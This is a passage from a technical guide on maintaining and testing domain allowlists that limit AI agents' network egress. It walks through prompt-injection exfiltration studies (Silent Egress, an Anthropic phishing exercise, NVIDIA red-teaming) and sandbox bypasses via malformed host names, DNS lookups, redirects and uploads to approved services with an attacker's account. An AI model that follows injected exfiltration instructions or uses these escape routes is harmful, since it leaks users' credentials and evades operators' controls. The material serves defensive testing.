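The simplest way to find unused entries is to check the proxy log. If no agent has used an entry for three months, its owner should explain why it is still on the list. Before removing a group of entries, the operator can compare the shorter list with a year of logs to find hosts that agents need only occasionally, such as for an annual report. A separate check should flag domain registrations that are about to expire. The operator should also investigate any entry that becomes active after months without use.

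Presets can make domains awkward to remove. OpenAI's documentation explains how to add domains to the Codex preset but not how to remove one, so a customer who wants to exclude rubyforge.org may have to start from the empty list. The egress proxy in *Avalon-M1* (2026) handles this better by applying the operator's own allow and deny rules before its presets, so the operator can block a dead host even if a preset allows it.

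### Owners and expiry dates

Each allowlist entry, like each connector, should have an owner and a deputy. If the owner leaves and nobody takes over the entry, the operator should remove it.

Permanent entries need review dates, but expiring them automatically can do more harm than good. If the entry for a model endpoint expires overnight, every agent that uses the model stops. Temporary exceptions, however, should expire automatically. Maiti lists them among the practical difficulties of network rules, because agents need short-term access to new destinations during development.

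An allowlist entry can expire when a task ends instead of on a set date. Superconductor's *Network sandboxing* describes a coding product in which a user can permit a blocked domain for one ticket or for the whole project. Permitting it for one ticket limits access to the work that needed the domain. Because project-wide permission is just as easy to click, an organisation should reserve that option for reviewers where the product allows it.

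An exception also has to stop working when it expires. The proxy in *Avalon-M1* can change a sandbox's policy while the sandbox is running, and it closes every connection opened under the old policy before reporting the change complete. If a firewall leaves existing connections open, the operator should restart the sandbox when an exception expires.

### Rules in version control

Keeping the rules in version control records who made each change, when and why, and makes a bad change easy to reverse. GitHub Next, GitHub's research group, documents agent workflows whose permitted domains are listed in the workflow file, so a reviewer can see a new host in the same pull request as the code that needs it.

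If the agent can edit the repository, the proxy should load the list only from an approved branch, and a person who owns the list should have to approve changes to it.

Role-based lists work well in this arrangement. All three of Maiti's planned roles need api.anthropic.com, so that entry can go in a shared file, with a short file of additions for each role. When a supplier changes a shared host, someone updates one line instead of three.

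### Organisation and project rules

Organisation-wide rules suit hosts that nearly every project needs, and settings that no project should be able to weaken. A host that only one project needs belongs in that project's list. GitHub combines organisation and repository rules for Copilot, and a repository can't delete an entry the organisation added. If an administrator adds a payroll supplier to the organisation's list to help one team, every repository's agent can contact it.

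Other products combine the levels differently. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, explained in a forum thread that an administrator's allowlist replaces the default list. An administrator who adds one internal host may therefore block the package registries by accident. Copying the defaults into the new list fixes this, but the administrator then has to keep the copy up to date.

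In Claude Code cloud sessions, administrators cannot impose one allowlist on every member's environments. An organisation's owner can save members repeated setup work by creating a shared environment with a standard list and making it the default, but members can still create and use their own environments.

### An illustrative estimate

If a company has 200 developers who each request three new entries per quarter, and each review takes 20 minutes, the 600 requests take 200 hours to review, or about two-fifths of a full-time job. These numbers are invented, and the result changes a lot with the assumptions.

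| Assumptions | Hours per quarter |
|---|---|
| 200 developers, 3 requests each, 20 minutes per review | 200 |
| The same, but 1 request each | 67 |
| The same, but 5 minutes per review | 50 |
| The same, but half the requests are repeats that take 1 minute | 105 |
| The same, but 6 requests each and 30 minutes per review | 600 |
| The first case, plus 1 hour of lost work for the developer per request | 800 |

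The last row suggests that delays can cost more than reviews. A company may save more by answering requests within minutes, or by letting developers use a narrow temporary exception while they wait, than by shortening each review.

Maintaining existing entries takes less time than adding new ones. If the company has 150 entries and spends ten minutes on each every quarter, that adds 25 hours. Handling four supplier host changes, at three hours each, adds another 12. The company would therefore save little time by cutting back on the removal of dead entries.

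None of this includes the extra computing cost when agents work around a block, which depends heavily on the model and the task.

### What each saving lets through

With a preset, the vendor does much of the upkeep and decides which hosts to include. If the vendor adds a host, the customer's agents may be able to contact it without the customer having reviewed it. New cloud environments for Claude Code start with a package-manager preset turned on. A user who lists three internal hosts and leaves the preset on has permitted those three plus the whole default list. Turning the preset off leaves only the three, apart from traffic such as GitHub and connectors that doesn't go through this list.

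Wildcards save work when a supplier uses many hosts. GitHub's reference lists twenty storage hosts individually, numbered 0 to 19. One wildcard for Azure storage would replace all twenty and keep working if GitHub added another, but it would also allow access to every other Azure customer's storage. Even a partial wildcard can be too broad. In the same reference, GitHub suggests that company firewalls allow `usagereports*.blob.core.windows.net` as a fallback for downloading usage reports. Azure customers choose their own storage names, so an outsider could register a matching one.

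GitHub's firewall for Copilot also treats a plain domain as covering all its subdomains. A customer who wants to allow less can enter a full URL, which limits the entry to one host and path. The customer will then have to update the entry if the supplier reorganises its site.

Automatic approval saves the most human time. Users can set it up themselves by choosing "always allow", but *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that this silently widens what the agent can do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that some users turn off prompts altogether because they would otherwise face hundreds in a session.

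A classifier is a better option than either. According to Hyrax, Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test where human testers stopped 13.6%. Anthropic also reports that business-plan users of this automatic mode complete about 25% more pull requests, although people who chose the mode may have been more productive anyway.

The classifier still let 11% of those commands through, and a mistake matters more when it adds a permanent entry than when it permits one command. Automatic approval is therefore best limited to temporary exceptions and requests that repeat an existing entry for the same role. A person should review any permanent entry for a new host, particularly if outsiders can open accounts there.

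## Testing the control and what experiments show

An operator can check an allowlist by sending harmless requests from inside the agent's sandbox and comparing the results with the expected ones. Several of the tests below would have caught faults in products already in use.

### Preparing the tests

The tester needs a server outside the organisation that isn't on the allowlist and logs everything it receives. An error inside the sandbox doesn't prove that nothing got out, because a request can time out after reaching its destination. Errors also vary. GitHub has a firewall for agents that run in its Actions service. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes a 403 error from the proxy when an agent requests an unlisted host, while GitHub's quick-start guide describes a timeout.

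The test data should be a made-up marker, such as a random string, so that a failed test leaks nothing of value.

It is best to run the test commands directly instead of asking the agent to, because a tester could easily mistake a refusal by the model for a working firewall. Embrace The Red found that Claude refused to contact well-known security-testing services but accepted an ordinary domain.

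Each test that should fail also needs a similar one that should succeed. Otherwise, a sandbox with a broken network connection would pass everything.

### The procedure

| Test | Expected result | Where to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Request an unlisted host, then a listed one | The proxy refuses the first and permits the second | Proxy log and test server |
| Empty the list and request hosts that normally work | Every request fails | Proxy log |
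| Connect directly to the unlisted server, ignoring the proxy, by name and by IP address | Neither connection opens | Test server |
| Look up a unique name under a domain the tester owns | The query never reaches that domain's name server | Name server's log |
| Request a page on a listed host that redirects to the unlisted server | The first request succeeds and the proxy refuses the second | Both servers |
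| Upload the marker to a listed service using an outside test account | The proxy rejects the upload | The outside account, which should stay empty |
| Have a connector send the marker to the unlisted server | The gateway or proxy refuses | Test server, for requests from any address |

### Unlisted hosts and misread names

The first test should include names that resemble one on the allowlist. Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages used to accept any host whose name began with a trusted name, so an attacker could have registered a longer name that passed the check. Comparing the whole host name prevents this. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24052* (2026), an entry in a Spanish database of software vulnerabilities, reports that version 1.0.111 fixed the flaw.

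Even a long set of tests can miss important cases. *Domain & Network Integration Test Analysis* (2026) reviews 56 automated tests of GitHub's firewall. As of 25 February, GitHub had tested a domain name that ended like a listed one, but none that began like one. Another test's title refers to blocking a subdomain, but the test passes only if the subdomain is reachable.

A less obvious fault affected Claude Code's network sandbox from its general release on 20 October 2025 until 31 March 2026. SecurityWeek reports that the proxy and the operating system parsed certain malformed host names differently, so the proxy matched a name to a permitted domain and approved the request, but the operating system connected to a different host. The sandbox would have passed the ordinary test with an unlisted host throughout that period. A thorough test therefore also includes malformed names, and the proxy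 should reject all of them before checking the list.

The researcher Aonan Guan, who reported this fault, objected that Anthropic gave it no CVE number and left it out of the release notes. Anthropic says it had found and fixed the problem before Guan reported it.

### An empty list

Operators are likely to choose an empty allowlist for their most sensitive work, so a bug in enforcing it can be especially damaging. Claude Code treated an empty list as permission for all traffic because of a bug in the library behind its sandbox. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), version 0.0.16 of the library fixed the bug. Claude Code received the fix 37 days after the sandbox's general release.

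A single request from a sandbox with an empty allowlist could have revealed the problem on the first day. The advisory helped users less because it named a library that, as Guan points out, most Claude Code users don't know exists.

Operators should also test what happens when the list is missing altogether, since software may treat a missing list differently from an empty one.

### Direct connections

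The direct connection test should use an unlisted host, because the correct result for a listed host depends on the design. If a sandbox's only way out is an explicit proxy, a direct connection fails even to a listed host. But GitHub's firewall redirects ordinary web traffic to its proxy regardless of the program's settings, so a direct connection to a listed host correctly succeeds.

The tester should then stop the proxy and try again. In GitHub's design, web connections time out when the proxy crashes, because the host machine's firewall drops any that don't come from the proxy. If traffic still gets through during the test, a proxy crash would leave the agent with open internet access.

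### Name lookups

A DNS lookup can deliver data even if it returns an error to the agent, so the tester has to check the name server's log. Embrace The Red found a DNS flaw in Claude Code, CVE-2025-55284, in which network diagnostic commands ran without the user's approval. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-55284 Detail* attributes the flaw to an overly broad list of commands that Claude Code treated as safe. Embrace The Red reported the flaw on 26 May 2025 and proposed requiring approval for those commands. Anthropic reported a fix on 6 June.

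Removing a few commands from a list of safe ones doesn't stop other programs from making DNS lookups, so the network also needs to block those lookups. Restricting the agent to trusted resolvers, as GitHub's firewall does, isn't enough, because the resolvers still forward unfamiliar names to the domain owner's server. GitHub's test analysis listed data leaks through DNS among the scenarios that no test covered.

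### Redirects

The tester can temporarily add their own host to the allowlist and put a redirect there. This would reveal the kind of fault that CodeWhale, a coding agent, had until version 0.8.22. According to Enginsight's *CVE-2026-45310*, its page-fetching tool checked the first address against a blocklist of internal addresses, then followed up to five redirects without checking again.

This test is worth repeating with the agent's own page-fetching tool, which may not use the same proxy as its commands.

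### Outside accounts and connectors

The outside-account test, which attempts an upload using credentials from an account outside the organization, is probably the most revealing test for a short list of well-known services. A proxy that checks only host names will permit the upload, as Anthropic's did in the Files API incident. The operator then has to add account binding, remove the entry or knowingly accept the risk. A second attempt with no credentials shows whether the service accepts anonymous submissions.

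The expected result for a connector depends on where it runs. GitHub's workflow firewall covers local MCP servers that the agent starts, so it should block their requests to an unlisted host. GitHub's firewall for Copilot's cloud agent doesn't cover MCP servers, so the marker may well reach that host without any warning on the pull request. With a remote connector, the gateway has to block the function because the proxy can't.

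### When to repeat the tests

The operator should repeat the tests after every update to the agent, the proxy or the list, since vendors don't always announce faults. Environments can also differ from their descriptions. Anthropic's September 2026 report on four security incidents found that test environments described to Claude models as simulations without internet access were connected to the internet by mistake.

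Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends checking the isolation before every cybersecurity evaluation. By default, the environment should permit connections only to the model's API. Testers should also first ask the model to look for a way out, and to stop and report if it finds one. A capable model may find a fault that a fixed procedure would miss. Testers should run this test under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox.

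### *Silent Egress*

These tests show whether a control works as configured. Researchers have to run attacks to find out how much it helps against an agent that follows malicious instructions.

In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested an agent built on qwen2.5:7b, a small open-weight model. The agent had private data in its context and could make web requests. In each run, the user asked it to summarise a web page, and its software automatically loaded the page's title, description and text. This material included an instruction to send the private data to an attacker's server.

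The researchers varied where the instruction appeared, whether the agent reached the page through a redirect, and whether the instruction asked for the data whole or in four pieces. They tried each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for 480 runs in total.

The attacker's server received a request in 423 runs (88.1%). In 95% of these successful attacks, the agent's answer to the user looked harmless, so a check on the answer would have missed the leak. The agent never contacted the server in 120 control runs with harmless pages.

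Attacks that asked the agent to send the data whole succeeded in 238 of 240 runs, compared with 185 of 240 when the agent had to split it. The second figure may overstate how well splitting worked, because a run counted as a success if at least one request arrived, even if the attacker didn't receive every piece.

Lan and colleagues then compared defences by turning each one on separately and running the simplest version of the attack 30 times under each condition.

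| Defence | Agent tried to send the data | Data got out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Warning in the system prompt | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Tags marking outside text as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Warning and tags | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Domain allowlist | 100% | 0% |
| Filter for suspicious addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 23.3% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking values | 0% | 0% |
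| All of these | 0% | 0% |

With the allowlist, the agent followed the attacker's instruction all 30 times and every request failed.

The perfect score was almost guaranteed because the researchers chose an attacker's domain that was clearly not on the list. The list contained three addresses belonging to a fictional company, plus example.com, and the attacker had no account on a listed service. The result therefore supports using an allowlist against unlisted hosts, but it doesn't show how often data would escape through a listed one. The paper mentions compromised legitimate sites and open redirects on trusted sites as ways around an allowlist. The researchers did not test leaks through DNS.

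The results for the other filters are harder to interpret. The address filter refused bare IP addresses, certain domain endings and paths containing words such as "collect". That word appears in the attack addresses printed in the paper, and an attacker could easily choose a different one. The paper calls this filter "redirect detection", but the filter didn't follow redirects.

The agent made no exfiltration attempts in the runs with the filter for random-looking values, so the filter had nothing to block. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided such values while the filter was active. But the filter acts only after the model makes a request, and the paper doesn't describe telling the model about it. The paper's example key also has an entropy (a measure of randomness) of about 3.85 bits per character, below the filter's threshold of 4.0, so the filter would have let the whole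 key through. Something else probably caused the drop in attempts, and these runs are weak evidence for relying on content filters.

The 88.1% figure is also a poor estimate for current commercial agents. The researchers used one small model with a minimal system prompt and put the private data directly in its context. They argue that stronger models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions more reliably. Gray Swan's tests suggest otherwise for recent Claude models, which rarely obeyed injected instructions on a first attempt.

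### Anthropic's phishing exercise

A stronger model doesn't help much when the malicious instructions come from the user. In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic emailed a colleague a prompt and asked them to run it in Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine setup work, but one step had Claude read the user's cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. The colleague ran it. When Anthropic tried the same prompt 25 times, Claude sent the data 24 times.

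Anthropic doesn't name the Claude model it used. The 25 tries measured how consistently Claude followed one prompt, so they don't show how often employees would fall for such an email or how often other prompts would work.

Anthropic concludes that only controls on the environment would work here, specifically a network rule that blocks the upload and a file rule that blocks access to the credentials. It doesn't report repeating the exercise with an allowlist. An allowlist should have stopped this version, because the data went to an outside server. A prompt that told the agent to upload the data to an approved service with the attacker's key would have been a harder test. The file rule would protect the credentials in either case, because the agent couldn't read them.

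### NVIDIA's red team

A red team attacks its own organisation's systems to find weaknesses. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes six months of such attacks on agents ranging from simple coding tools to assistants that run continuously. Most of the agents were connected to a chat service.

Without egress controls, the attacking team could make the agent open a connection to their machine, then use it to control the agent's machine directly. Under strict egress limits, they had to persuade the agent to carry out every step, and when it began refusing, they sometimes had to restart the session. This made the attacks slower and their results less reliable. An allowlist can therefore make a model's resistance more valuable, because the attacker needs the model's cooperation at every step.

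The team could still often obtain credentials through the chat interface by gradually leading the agent through what looked like a debugging problem until it revealed them in its replies. The network limits didn't stop this because the chat was an approved channel. Either restricting who could talk to the agent or keeping the credentials out of its environment would have helped.

NVIDIA gives no success rates and doesn't name the models, so the article doesn't show how much the limits slowed an attack. It also recommends NVIDIA's own sandbox, OpenShell. The account still adds to *Silent Egress* because the red team changed its methods when a control hindered it.

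None of these three sources compares the same attack with and without an allowlist when the attacker has an account on a listed service. Commey's small test comes closer, since most of its attacks succeeded against a plain list of permitted hosts and tools. A useful next experiment would repeat the *Silent Egress* runs but replace the attacker's server with the attacker's account on a listed service, first with host checks alone and then with account binding.

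### What proxy logs reveal

Refused requests are the easiest to investigate. If an agent reads a stranger's bug report and then tries to contact an unrelated host, someone should find out why, even though the proxy stopped the request. Network logs can also reveal a mistake in the environment. Anthropic says a more thorough review of transcripts or network logs might have prevented the security incidents it disclosed in July, or made them less likely.

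With TLS interception turned on, GitHub's workflow firewall can log full URLs. These may contain the data the agent tried to send, so the log needs as much protection as the data. Copilot's warnings about blocked requests need the same protection, because anyone may be able to read them in a public repository.

An allowlist doesn't refuse a connection that leaks data through an approved service. In the Files API incident, a log of host names would have shown a permitted connection to api.anthropic.com, as it would for Claude's normal work. The service accepted the key and completed the upload without an error. Logging the path as well would help if the agent doesn't normally upload files, but otherwise only the account would look unusual.

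A proxy that decrypts traffic should record which account each request uses. It can log a fingerprint of the account's key instead of the key itself, and raise an alert when an unfamiliar fingerprint appears. If the agent leaks data through the organisation's own account, the fingerprint will be familiar and won't raise an alert. The investigator then needs the service's audit log to see who received the data, and the agent's transcript to see what the agent had read before the leak.

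Checking requests one at a time can also miss a leak. In the paper's example, a key is split across requests that each carry only four characters, which could pass for ordinary usage data. Lan and colleagues recommend looking for patterns across several requests. An operator can do this by totaling the number and size of requests to each destination during a task, although a stolen password may be too small to stand out.

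Unexpected traffic was very easy to spot in *Silent Egress* because summarising a page required no further requests. A coding agent may make hundreds of legitimate requests to package registries and code hosts, so unexpected ones will be much harder to find in its log.

A decoy can reveal a leak that looks normal in the log. For example, the operator can leave a fake key in the sandbox and set an alert for any attempt to use it. The alert works however the key leaked, but only once someone tries to use it. Anthropic used a marker for a related purpose after its phishing exercise. Staff had shared the malicious prompt in Slack, then realised that some internal agents read Slack, so they added a distinctive string to the thread to help them notice if an agent picked it up.

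Operators also need to check that their monitoring works with the sandbox. Companies often run endpoint detection software, which monitors employees' computers for suspicious activity, but Anthropic's customers found that theirs couldn't detect activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve Cowork's event logs afterwards to help with an investigation, but live monitoring requires a proxy outside the virtual machine that sends alerts as requests happen.
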